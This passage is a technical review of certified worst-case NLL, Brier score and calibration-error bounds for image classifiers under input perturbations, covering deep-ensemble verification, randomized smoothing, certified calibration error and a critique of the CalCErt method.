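The sum of the squared probabilities is never more than the largest probability. So if the correct class has the largest probability, the derivative is positive, and raising any wrong logit makes the score worse. If the correct class has the largest logit everywhere in the box, the worst Brier score is therefore at the same corner as the worst NLL, with the correct logit at its lower limit and all the others at their upper limits. This holds for any number of classes.

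The shortcut can fail when the prediction may be wrong. Suppose class 2 were the correct class in the running example. With z_2 at its lower limit and the other two logits at their upper limits, the Brier score is 1.643. Moving z_3 to its lower limit raises the score to 1.741, because more of the probability then goes to class 1, and a given amount of misplaced probability produces a higher score when it is concentrated on one class than when it is split between two.

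When there are too many corners to check, Vertex-Softmax can still maximise the affine chord bound exactly over the box, because the bound's coefficients are fixed.

### Why chords are still useful

Like Vertex-Softmax, the corner method is exact only for the box, and a real network may be unable to reach the worst corner. The three-class example from the discussion of NLL shows how much this can matter. There, a hidden value h between 0 and 1 determines both differences:

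z_2 − z_1 = h − 2 and z_3 − z_1 = −h − 1

Each difference lies between −2 and −1, and the two always add up to −3, so they can't both be −1. The corner method nevertheless sets both to −1 and returns a Brier score of 0.270. The true worst score is 0.180, which occurs when h is 0 or 1.

The chord bound can use this connection because it is linear in the probabilities, so a solver can maximise it subject to constraints that link the probabilities to h. The exponential-reciprocal bound replaces e^(z_2 − z_1) and e^(z_3 − z_1) with their chords. In this example, the chords add up to e^(−1) + e^(−2) = 0.503 for every value of h, so p_1 is at least 1/1.503 = 0.665. With this constraint, the chord bound on the Brier score is 0.191.

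A gap remains because the chord for p_1 still starts at 0.576, the minimum over the box. The solver has proved that p_1 can't fall below 0.665, so the verifier can start the chord there and solve the problem again. The bound then drops to 0.180, which is exact.

Checking corners also takes much more computation for a deep ensemble. Five networks with ten classes have 45 wrong-class logits in total, which gives about 35 trillion corners. Checking them all would still allow a different worst input for each network. The chord bound needs only a lower and an upper limit on each of the ensemble's averaged probabilities, which Wei and colleagues obtain by averaging the limits of the individual networks. The bound remains linear in every network's probabilities, so the solver can maximise it while requiring all the networks to share one input.

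## Results on deep ensembles

Wei and colleagues tested these methods on three deep ensembles of five networks each, two trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they solved one optimisation problem covering all five networks. They relaxed the softmax outputs and used the chord bound for the Brier score.

### The full program

The solver chooses a perturbed input x, together with the neuron values, logits and probabilities of each network. Write p_k^(m) for the probability that network m gives to class k. The choices have to satisfy these constraints:

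- Each pixel of x is within ε of its original value. All five networks receive the same x.
- In every hidden layer, the weighted sums are exact. A ReLU whose input could be negative or positive gets a triangle, and the others are already linear.
- The logits are exact weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values.
- In each network, the probability of the correct class is at least its convex lower bound L(z), and the probability of each wrong class is at most its concave upper bound U(z). The constant bounds apply as well.
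- Each network's probabilities are non-negative and sum to one.

Linear bound propagation runs first. It supplies the limits on each neuron and logit that the triangles and softmax bounds need.

The ensemble's forecast is the average of the five networks' forecasts:

p_k = (p_k^(1) + … + p_k^(5)) / 5

For the NLL, the solver maximises −p_y. For the Brier score, it maximises the chord bound.

The resulting bound is sound but can be loose, because the constraints also allow combinations of values that no image produces. As written, for example, they let pixel values fall below 0 or rise above 1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, so half of their allowed range is below 0.

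Averaging keeps the problem tractable because an average is a linear function. Each network's constraints define a convex set, and requiring the networks to share an input keeps the combined set convex. A sixth network would add variables and constraints of the same kinds, so the size of the problem would grow in proportion to the number of networks.

This works for the Brier score only with the chords. Squaring the ensemble's probability p_k for a class produces products of different networks' probabilities, such as p_k^(1) p_k^(2). The chord replaces the square with a multiple of p_k, which is again a plain sum over the networks.

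### The networks and the tests

All the networks are small and fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer:

| Ensemble | Hidden layers in each network | Training | Accuracy of each network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST | 2 layers of 10 neurons | Ordinary | About 94.5% |
| Large MNIST | 3 layers of 100 neurons | Adversarial | About 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | Adversarial | 28% to 43% |

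The small MNIST ensemble has 100 hidden neurons in total, and the large one has 1,500. The CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy is low, though above the 10% expected from guessing.

Wei and colleagues bounded both scores for the first 100 test images of each dataset and averaged the results. They allowed each pixel to change by 2, 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 256, and also by 5 or 6 for the large MNIST ensemble. They solved the optimization problems with SCS, a general-purpose solver that returns approximate solutions, so the last digits of the bounds are not exact.

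The experiments compared three pairs of softmax bounds. The first pair was the earlier linear bounds. The other two combined the log-sum-exp upper bound with either the exponential-reciprocal lower bound or the log-sum-exp lower bound that subtracts the logit with the highest midpoint. The exponential-reciprocal upper bound was also planned, but the solver SCS did not converge with it.

They also ran a PGD attack on the two MNIST ensembles, but reported no attack scores for CIFAR-10. The table shows the best certified bound from the three pairs:

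| Ensemble and radius | NLL: clean | NLL: attack | NLL: certified | Brier: clean | Brier: attack | Brier: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST, 2/256 | 0.105 | 0.202 | 0.251 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.131 |
| Small MNIST, 3/256 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.234 |
| Small MNIST, 4/256 | 0.105 | 0.407 | 0.690 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.403 |
| Large MNIST, 2/256 | 0.0150 | 0.0196 | 0.0210 | 0.00373 | 0.00584 | 0.00659 |
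| Large MNIST, 4/256 | 0.0150 | 0.0252 | 0.0326 | 0.00373 | 0.00847 | 0.01350 |
| Large MNIST, 6/256 | 0.0150 | 0.0325 | 0.0585 | 0.00373 | 0.01125 | 0.03206 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/256 | 1.538 | – | 2.014 | 0.690 | – | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10, 3/256 | 1.538 | – | 2.433 | 0.690 | – | 1.114 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/256 | 1.538 | – | 2.940 | 0.690 | – | 1.324 |

### What the MNIST bounds guarantee

The large ensemble has a certified average Brier score of at most 0.03206 over 100 images at radius 6/256, so no attack within that radius can make more than six of the predictions wrong. The NLL bound of 0.0585 at the same radius implies that the ECE on these images stays below about 0.057. Wei and colleagues did not report the limit on wrong predictions or the ECE bound, but both follow from the inequalities derived earlier.

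For the small ensemble at 4/256, the same reasoning guarantees very little. The Brier bound of 0.403 allows up to 80 of the 100 predictions to be wrong, and the NLL bound of 0.690 allows up to 99. The attack scores suggest the real damage is much smaller, but they can't prove it.

Solving a separate problem for the Brier score is worthwhile because the resulting certificates are tighter than any that the NLL certificates imply. The Brier score is at most 2(1 − p_y)², which is never more than about 0.815 times −log p_y. An average NLL of at most 0.690 therefore limits the average Brier score to 0.562, while the chord method gives a bound of 0.403. For the large ensemble at 6/256, the two bounds are 0.048 and 0.032.

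### The gap between attack and certificate

For the large ensemble at a perturbation size of 2/256, the worst average NLL is between 0.0196, the value under attack, and 0.0210, the certified bound, so the certificate overstates it by at most about 7%. At 6/256, the certified NLL is 1.8 times the NLL under attack.

The small ensemble has wider gaps than the large one at the same radius, even though it has far fewer neurons to relax. The large ensemble's adversarial training may explain this, since such training tends to make a network's outputs change less across the perturbation set. But the ensembles differ in both size and training, so these tests can't separate the two effects.

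The gap between the certified bound and the attack score is wider for the Brier score than for the NLL at every radius tested. For the small ensemble at 4/256, the certified bound is 1.7 times the attack score for the NLL and 3.9 times for the Brier score. In the same setting, the certified increase over the clean score is about twice the increase under attack for the NLL and more than six times for the Brier score.

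Part of this difference comes from the chords, which only the Brier bound needs. With ten classes, the chords can inflate the worst score by a factor of at most 1.8, provided the lower limit on the correct class's probability is exact. That leaves a factor of at least 2.1 to explain. Some of it may come from loose limits on the probabilities, which determine both how low p_y can go and the chords' endpoints in the Brier bound.

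The attack may also have been weak. Wei and colleagues don't state how many steps or restarts it used, or whether it targeted the Brier score separately. An input that maximises the NLL need not maximise the Brier score. Running a stronger attack separately for each score would be an easy way to check how much of the gap remains.

### How much the softmax bounds matter

The new softmax bounds, the main contribution of Wei and colleagues, improved the certified scores only slightly. For the small ensemble at radius 4/256, the certified NLL fell from 0.726 with the linear bounds to 0.690 with the best new pair, and the certified Brier score fell from 0.417 to 0.403. Across both MNIST ensembles and all radii, the new bounds closed 4% to 22% of the gap between the scores certified by the linear bounds and those reached by the attack.

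The rest of the gap must come from the attack or from other parts of the program, such as the ReLU triangles, the logit limits and the chords. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reached a similar conclusion about attention networks. Some looseness remains even with an exact answer for each softmax over its box, and they attribute it to the surrounding verifier. Branch and bound on the neurons would remove some of this looseness. Wei and colleagues note that their program could run inside such a search, but they did not test this.

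Which of the two new lower bounds was tighter varied by ensemble. The log-sum-exp bound was tighter for the small MNIST ensemble, with an NLL bound of 0.251 against 0.261 at 2/256. The exponential-reciprocal bound was tighter for CIFAR-10, with an NLL bound of 2.940 against 3.013 at 4/256. The two gave identical results for the large MNIST ensemble, as they must when the correct class's logit has the highest midpoint. Since both bounds are convex, a solver could impose them together, which would be at least as tight as using either alone.

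### CIFAR-10 and the uniform benchmark

As the radius grows, the CIFAR-10 certificates soon become worse than the score of a uniform forecast, which gives all ten classes equal probability. The best certified NLL first exceeds the uniform score of 2.303 at a radius of 3/256, where it is 2.433. The best certified Brier score is already above the uniform score of 0.9 at 2/256, where it is 0.917.

The certified scores are upper bounds, and without attack scores for CIFAR-10, we can't tell how much of the increase an attack could cause. The ensemble's clean Brier score of 0.690 is also already close to the benchmark, so even a moderately loose bound will exceed the benchmark.

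The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a good CIFAR-10 classifier. Much better networks exist that are also easy to verify. One network that De Palma and colleagues trained for certification at 2/255 classifies 80.09% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and branch and bound certifies the label for 63.78% of the test images at that radius. An ensemble of such networks would start much further below the benchmark, but they would also be far larger than any that Wei and colleagues tested.

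### Run times and separate analysis

On one CPU, each image took the following average times with the three pairs of softmax bounds:

| Dataset | Linear | Exponential-reciprocal lower bound | Log-sum-exp lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (small ensemble) | 10.9 s | 91.6 s | 92.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 s | 95.3 s | 95.5 s |

At 92 seconds per image, bounding one score at one radius for all 10,000 MNIST test images would take nearly 11 days on one CPU. Wei and colleagues caution that these times only confirm that the problems are solvable. CVXPY, which they used to set up the problems, takes time to convert each one to a standard form, and the solver, SCS, isn't customised for this task, so a purpose-built solver could be much faster.

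A simpler way to save time is to bound each network's worst score separately and average the five results. This is sound but looser for two reasons: the networks may have different worst perturbations, and the average of their scores can exceed the score of their averaged prediction. Suppose an ensemble has two networks and the perturbation is described by a number h between 0 and 1. The first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 − 0.4h, and the second gives it 0.5 + 0.4h. Their average is always 0.7, so the ensemble's NLL is always 0.357. Each network's probability can fall to 0.5, however, so averaging their separate worst-case NLLs gives a bound of 0.693.

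Scoring each network separately and then averaging the scores loses the benefit of averaging their probabilities. At h = 0 the networks have NLLs of 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The NLL and the Brier score are both convex in the probabilities, so the average of the networks' scores is never below the score of their average forecast.

The bound in this example is looser mainly for the second reason, which is that each network can have its own worst input. The first network is worst at h = 1 and the second at h = 0. Each gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 at its worst input, so the separate bound is 0.693. Wei and colleagues mention only this second reason. For the NLL, averaging the networks' minimum probabilities before taking the logarithm removes the first source of looseness.

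In practice, separate analysis cost little accuracy. For the small MNIST ensemble, it raised the best bounds by only 2% to 5%:

| Score and radius | Joint analysis | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, 2/256 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| NLL, 4/256 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| Brier, 2/256 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Brier, 4/256 | 0.403 | 0.412 |

Separate analysis also cut the time per image from about 92 to 43 seconds with the new softmax bounds, and from 10.9 to 3.4 seconds with the linear ones. The fastest combination, separate analysis with linear bounds, is about 27 times as fast as the slowest, but its bounds are 4% to 8% higher. At 4/256, for example, its bound on NLL is 0.732 instead of 0.690. For a large test set, the faster combination is probably worthwhile, and the time saved might be better used to split neurons.

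The small loss suggests that the five networks have similar worst inputs, at least within the relaxed problem. This is plausible because they share an architecture and training data, and attacks computed on one network often work on others. Ensembles of more varied networks might benefit more from joint analysis.

### Later work

No published study seems to have replicated these results or tested either score on larger deep ensembles. Later papers have considered the softmax bounds but not the scores. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, as well as Liu and colleagues, compared their own methods with the log-sum-exp bounds, but for certifying the predicted labels of attention networks.

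Work on certifying ensembles has also focused on labels. *CEAR* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to an ensemble's input and estimates how often the ensemble predicts its most likely class. If a lower confidence limit on this frequency exceeds one half, the method returns a radius within which the label can't change. The method doesn't bound the NLL or Brier score.

The closest larger test is by De Palma and colleagues, who bounded the worst-case NLL of single seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks. Besides the branch-and-bound results on 100 held-out images described earlier, they bounded the loss on the full test set of 10,000 images using interval and linear bound propagation, which take less compute. They plotted these bounds next to the loss under a 40-step PGD attack but did not list the values. The bounds converged as the certified bound got more weight in training, so for networks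 trained this way, an NLL certificate that takes little compute may be nearly as tight as one that takes much more. De Palma and colleagues tested no ensembles and did not bound the Brier score.

The radii in the ensemble tests are small compared with those in their MNIST results. One of their networks has 99.30% clean accuracy and 98.43% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, more than four times the largest radius that Wei and colleagues used. Networks like this would suit a larger test of certified ensemble scores.

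## Bounds for smoothed classifiers and for calibration error

The deterministic ensemble bounds track every neuron, so they take more computation as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, which makes it practical for ImageNet-sized networks. However, it certifies a modified classifier that averages the network's outputs over random noise added to the input. Its guarantees also hold only with high probability.

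### How averaging over noise fixes a label

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image and predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often across many noisy copies. A small perturbation of the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't much change how often the base classifier chooses each class.

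To find out how much the vote can change, suppose the network chooses the top class for a share p of the copies. In the worst case, the region where it chooses that class ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, so the shift moves as many copies as possible across the boundary. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r then reduces the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top class keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, that radius is 0.64.

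Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on p, which has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high. If this limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit on p is slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

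More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Within a radius of 1, an attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate without perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy without perturbations was 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) names this computation time and the probabilistic guarantee as the main drawbacks of smoothing.

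### Limits on confidence

Voting discards the network's confidence, because a copy classified with confidence 0.51 counts as much as one classified with 0.99. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that an image's certified radius had little relation to the network's confidence in it.

The alternative is to average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that this average can't change quickly either. If a class has average probability z, then after any perturbation of length at most R it lies between

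Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

Kumar and colleagues derive the same limits, which Emde and colleagues call the "standard" certificate. For example, with a confidence of 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the limits are Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) ± R/σ) = Φ(1.282 ± 0.5), or 0.783 and 0.963.

These figures assume that we know the average exactly. If we estimate it from 100,000 copies with a failure probability of 0.001, we first have to subtract a sampling margin of 0.006, which reduces the lower limit to 0.773.

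The standard limits use only the average, so they allow for a network that has confidence 1 on some copies and 0 on the rest. Kumar and colleagues get tighter limits by also using the distribution of confidence across the copies. Suppose half the copies have confidence 0.8 and half have 1.0, so the average is again 0.9. We can write this average as

0.8 × P(confidence is at least 0.8) + 0.2 × P(confidence is 1.0)

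The two probabilities are 1 and 0.5, and the formula for votes limits how far each can fall. The first stays at 1, and the second can fall no lower than Φ(0 − 0.5) = 0.309. The lower limit is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.309 = 0.862, compared with 0.783 from the average alone. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is 0.938.

The difference between the standard and distribution-based lower limits is largest when the network has nearly the same confidence on every copy. If that confidence is always 0.55, the average can't move, but the standard limit at R/σ = 0.5 is 0.354. With 100,000 copies, the distribution-based limit is 0.538, which is below 0.55 only because of the sampling margin. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead tightens smoothing guarantees by using a known limit on how fast the network's own output changes. This helps most at low confidence.

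### The certified Brier score

Emde and colleagues combine the two kinds of certificate. They use the vote to prove that a label can't change within radius R, and the average to bound the confidence between l and u. Their score is the top-label Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness.

If the predicted label is fixed, the prediction stays correct or stays wrong. The squared gap is (1 − confidence)² for a correct prediction, with a maximum of (1 − l)², and confidence² for a wrong one, with a maximum of u². The certified Brier score is the average of these maxima over all predictions.

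Here is the calculation for four predictions with the standard limits, R/σ = 0.5 and no sampling margin:

| Prediction | Confidence | Certified range | Worst confidence | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.95 | 0.874 to 0.984 | 0.874 | 0.016 |
| B (correct) | 0.90 | 0.783 to 0.963 | 0.783 | 0.047 |
| C (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.634 to 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.828 |
| D (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.510 to 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.718 |

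The certified score is 0.402, compared with 0.286 without an attack. No smaller bound is sound if we know only the ranges and labels. The real worst case may be lower, because there may be no perturbation that pushes a confidence to the end of its range.

The vote and the average can favour different classes. Suppose a two-class network gives class 1 probability 0.51 on 60% of the copies and 0.01 on the rest. Class 1 wins the vote, but its average probability is 0.31, so class 2 has the higher average, 0.69. Emde and colleagues take correctness from the vote and confidence from the highest average. Their bound holds for this combination, but when the classes differ, it compares the confidence in one class with the correctness of the other.

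The failure probability also applies to each image separately. If each of 500 images independently had a 0.001 chance of a wrong limit, the chance of at least one wrong limit would be 39%. A single wrong limit would matter little for the average score, since one image can change that average by at most 0.002.

### Which predictions the score leaves out

Emde and colleagues include a prediction in the score at radius R only if they can certify its label at that radius. An attacker may be able to flip the labels of the excluded predictions, so these could include the worst failures. Suppose half of a test set is included and has a certified score of 0.25. Each excluded prediction could have a squared gap of up to 1, so without further information the bound for the whole set is 0.625.

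This selection also makes networks hard to compare. Emde and colleagues evaluated several CIFAR-10 networks at radius 1.0. One had a certified accuracy of 37.2% and a certified Brier score of 0.465. Another had a much better score, 0.220, but a certified accuracy of only 26.9%. Its score may be better partly because it leaves out more of the difficult images.

The set of included images also shrinks as the radius grows. Emde and colleagues checked the effect on CIFAR-10 by tracking only the images they could certify at every radius shown. These images had much lower scores than the full set of certifiable images, and their scores rose little at small and medium radii. As harder images drop out, the average therefore increasingly reflects the easiest ones and understates the damage from larger perturbations.

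Smoothing can also bound the NLL and the summed Brier score without leaving anything out. The limits on average probabilities hold for every class, including the correct one, whether or not the predicted label can change. If the correct class has average probability p_y, then

NLL ≤ −log Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ)

For p_y = 0.9 and R/σ = 0.5, the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.783, so the NLL is at most 0.245. When the correct class has probability p, the summed Brier score is at most 2(1 − p)², which gives a bound of 0.094 here. Emde and colleagues do not report these bounds, but they follow from the confidence limits.

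### Why calibration error has a different worst case

The confidences that maximise the Brier score do not always maximise the ECE, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Suppose we sort the four predictions above into bins of width 0.2. At the confidences that maximise the Brier score, A, C and D are all in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1. A is underconfident by 0.126, while C and D are overconfident by 0.910 and 0.847. The net gap in that bin is 1.631, and B adds 0.217 in the bin below, so the ECE is (1.631 + 0.217)/4 = 0.462.

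An attacker can increase the ECE further, to 0.490, by raising the confidence of A to 0.984. A then cancels less of the overconfidence of C and D, although its own forecast improves and the Brier score falls from 0.402 to 0.398. Checking all 12 ways to place the predictions in bins shows that 0.490 is the maximum ECE.

Emde and colleagues call the highest ECE that an attacker can cause the certified calibration error. They write the search for it as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each prediction n and bin m, it has a variable a_nm, which is 1 if the prediction is in the bin and 0 otherwise, and a confidence z_nm. With c_n for correctness, the program maximises

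(1/N) × the sum over bins of |the sum over predictions of a_nm(c_n − z_nm)|

Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and the prediction's certified range. If the bin and the range don't overlap, a_nm must be 0.

### A solver that can miss the maximum

Emde and colleagues solve the program with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It starts by allowing fractional bin assignments, then alternates between adjusting the assignments and the confidences. Penalties for breaking the constraints grow until each assignment is almost exactly 0 or 1. With 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, the method took less than two minutes on one graphics card.

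ADMM can stop short of the maximum for a problem like this and return too low an error, so its result is an estimate and not a sound upper bound. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it the approximate certified calibration error. The estimate can also exceed the true worst case, because the certified ranges may include confidences that no perturbation produces.

Emde and colleagues compared ADMM with gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE. ADMM found errors up to about 0.2 higher, so gradient ascent often fell well short of the maximum. With a single group of settings, ADMM matched or beat the best of 2,000 gradient-ascent runs in 17 of 19 cases. In the other two, ADMM must have missed the maximum. For their later comparisons, they report the highest of 16 ADMM runs, which makes a large miss less likely but does not rule it out.

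The ECE never exceeds the mean absolute gap, so the largest possible mean gap is a sound upper bound on the ECE and can be found without a search. Each gap is largest at the same confidence that maximises the Brier score, so the bound for the four predictions is (0.126 + 0.217 + 0.910 + 0.847)/4 = 0.525. The true maximum ECE is 0.490. The square root of the certified Brier score gives a looser bound of 0.634.

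If the bins are fixed, a short argument that Emde and colleagues do not use gives the exact maximum ECE over the certified ranges. Once each bin is assumed to be underconfident or overconfident overall, the absolute values disappear from the formula, and each prediction's bin and confidence can be chosen separately to add the most to the total. A wrong assumption about a bin can only lower the total, so the highest total over all possible combinations of assumptions is the exact maximum. Fifteen bins give 2^15 = 32,768 combinations, which a computer can check quickly even for thousands of predictions. The result is a sound bound on the ECE of the included predictions, provided that the labels and ranges are correct. The method does not work for bins that each hold the same number of predictions, because their edges move with the confidences.

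### Certified scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Emde and colleagues computed certified Brier scores for the smoothed networks of Cohen and colleagues, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. They used the standard confidence limits, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001.

At radius 0.25, the certified score of lightly smoothed networks was roughly double their score without perturbation, while that of heavily smoothed networks rose by less than half. This is because the limits depend on R and σ only through the ratio R/σ. At this radius, a confidence of 0.9 could fall to 0.611 with σ = 0.25 but only to 0.849 with σ = 1. However, heavily smoothed networks had worse scores at small radii, so the best σ depends on the radius the user cares about.

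### Training against calibration attacks

Salman and colleagues had already developed a form of adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. It searches for a perturbation that raises the NLL of the averaged probabilities, then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. In adversarial calibration training, Emde and colleagues instead choose the perturbation to maximise either the Brier score or the ADMM estimate of calibration error, but still train the network to reduce the NLL.

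They started from networks that Salman and colleagues had trained and continued training for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with many different settings. For each method and radius, they report the best score among networks whose certified accuracy was within three points of the highest. This part of the work uses the tighter, distribution-based limits. The certified Brier scores on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

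| Training | R = 0.05 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 8.70 | 10.94 | 28.88 | 36.25 |
| More of the original training | 8.09 | 10.12 | 20.86 | 31.89 |
| Attacks on the Brier score | 8.10 | 10.20 | 19.38 | 32.54 |
| Attacks on calibration error | 8.82 | 10.73 | 20.94 | 24.87 |

At radius 1.0, training against attacks on calibration error lowered the certified score from 36.25 to 24.87. Extending the original training for longer lowered it to 31.89, so the new attacks account for only about 60% of the reduction. At smaller radii, training against these attacks did no better than extending the original training. The estimated calibration error at radius 1.0 fell similarly, from 56.36% for the original networks to 51.71% after extended original training and 47.08% after training against attacks on calibration error.

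Training against attacks on calibration error also lowered the certified Brier score at radius 1.0 on other datasets of small images, from 43.71% to 32.04% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.64% to 26.08% on SVHN (photographed house numbers). Emde and colleagues do not compare these results with longer ordinary training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra epochs.

On ImageNet, the effects were marginal. At radius 1.0, the certified Brier score fell from 45.84% to 44.41% after training with attacks on calibration error and to 43.48% after training with attacks on the Brier score. To save computation, Emde and colleagues used only 10,000 noisy copies per image in this comparison, which seems to have affected the score more than the training did. A separate table gives a certified score of 35.16%, more than ten points lower, for what appears to be the same original network.

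Sampling margins can explain a difference of this size. The network has σ = 0.5, so R/σ is 2. Suppose it classifies every noisy copy of an image correctly with confidence 1. With 100,000 copies, the distribution-based lower limit on its confidence is 0.692, which adds 0.095 to the certified score. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 0.526, which adds 0.225. At large radii, a high certified score can therefore come mostly from using too few samples.

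### CalCErt: bounding each bin of an ordinary network

Smoothing replaces the network with a slower and usually less accurate classifier. Fillioux and colleagues want to certify a trained network as it is. Their method, CalCErt, bounds the calibration error of each confidence bin on medical images. For perturbations of ℓ2 length at most R, the bound is

error without perturbation + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + L × R

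where m is the number of images in the bin and α = 0.05. The middle term is meant to cover changes in accuracy. L is a limit on how fast the confidence can change, so L × R is meant to cover changes in mean confidence. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin that, according to L, no perturbation can move them out of it.

L × R is a sound limit only if L is at least as large as the steepest slope of the confidence anywhere in the ball. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines this slope, the Lipschitz constant, as the largest gradient norm over all inputs. Finding its exact value is NP-complete even within one small ball, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Fillioux and colleagues instead compute the gradient norm at each original image, which they describe as a first-order approximation,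 and use the largest value in the bin.

This approximation can be far too low, because the softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of 5 for an image, and a perturbation of length t can reduce this to 5 − 50t. The confidence is 0.993 and its slope at the image is 0.33, so for R = 0.1 the approximation gives a maximum fall of only 0.033. But at t = 0.1 the logit difference reaches zero and the confidence falls to 0.5, a drop about 15 times as large. Using the steepest slope in the ball, 12.5, gives L × R = 1.25, which is a sound bound but a useless one because calibration error can't exceed 1.

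Measuring the gradient at more points would help but still wouldn't prove a bound. The earlier method CLEVER estimates the steepest slope from many random points. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that it can still overestimate how large a perturbation must be to make a network misclassify an input.

A more basic problem is that the middle term doesn't account for how an attack changes the predictions. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the accuracy on a random sample is likely to be from the accuracy on the population it came from. With 1,000 images in a bin, the term is 0.043, and it approaches zero as the number of images grows, but the accuracy lost to an attack does not shrink with more images.

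CalCErt's bound can fail even if L is exactly right. Suppose 1,000 images all receive the forecast (0.45, 0.43, 0.12), and the predicted class is correct for 45% of them, so the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. An attacker can move at most 0.02 of probability from the top class to the second, so L × R is 0.02. The attacker does this only to the correctly classified images, whose forecasts become (0.43, 0.45, 0.12). Every prediction is now wrong, but the confidence is still 0.45. The calibration error is therefore 0.45, but the bound is only 0 + 0.043 + 0.02 = 0.063.

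Fillioux and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee accuracy under attack. Calibration error depends on accuracy, so any bound on calibration error has to account for predicted labels that change under attack. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by including only predictions whose labels are certified not to change.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 medical image datasets with R = 0.1. They computed the bounds on validation images, then measured calibration error on separate test images perturbed by random noise or one of four standard attacks. Coverage is the share of bins in which the measured error stayed within the bound. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, average coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99 on the eight datasets whose test images resembled the validation images. Two simpler methods, whose bound is the calibration error measured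 on perturbed validation images, mostly had coverage below 0.5.

CalCErt thus predicts calibration error under attack much better than these alternatives, but in some settings the bound failed in up to 10% of bins. Since α is 0.05, random sampling could explain failures in about 5% of bins, but a sound bound should not fail more often than that. Stronger attacks might make it fail in more bins, because none of the four attacks specifically targets calibration. The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers, the bound and the measured error differed by 0.32 to 0.50 on average.

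Coverage was much lower on the three datasets whose test images differed from the validation images. For a ResNet-18 under PGD, it was 0.23, compared with 0.95 on the other eight datasets. The statistical argument assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it doesn't guarantee the bound when a hospital's images differ from those used to compute it.

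## What the certificates guarantee and what they do not

A certificate for an ordinary, deterministic network concerns one classifier with fixed weights, one input x* with its correct class y, and one perturbation set. It consists of a number b such that

S(p(x), y) ≤ b for every x in B(x*, ε)

where S is the NLL or the Brier score. The inequality holds whatever method an attacker uses, even if the attacker knows every weight and has unlimited computing power. But only x may vary. Retraining the network, or even storing its weights with fewer digits, creates a different classifier that needs a new proof.

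### Inputs without a label

Both scores compare a forecast with the correct class. A developer can therefore use certificates to audit a labelled test set, but can't compute one for a deployed model's prediction while the correct class is still unknown.

Taking the largest bound over all K possible labels never gives a better bound than the uniform benchmark. At any input, at least one class has a probability of 1/K or less. If that class is correct, the NLL is at least log K and the Brier score is at least 1 − 1/K. The Brier bound holds because the score equals 1 − 2p_y plus the sum of the squared probabilities, and that sum is at least 1/K. In the running three-class example, the probability of class 2 can fall to 0.042, so the NLL bound without a label is 3.17, while the benchmark is 1.10.

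A verifier can still bound each probability without knowing the correct class. In the same example, the bounds prove that the probability of class 1 stays between 0.576 and 0.909 under small changes to the input, but they don't show that this confidence is justified.

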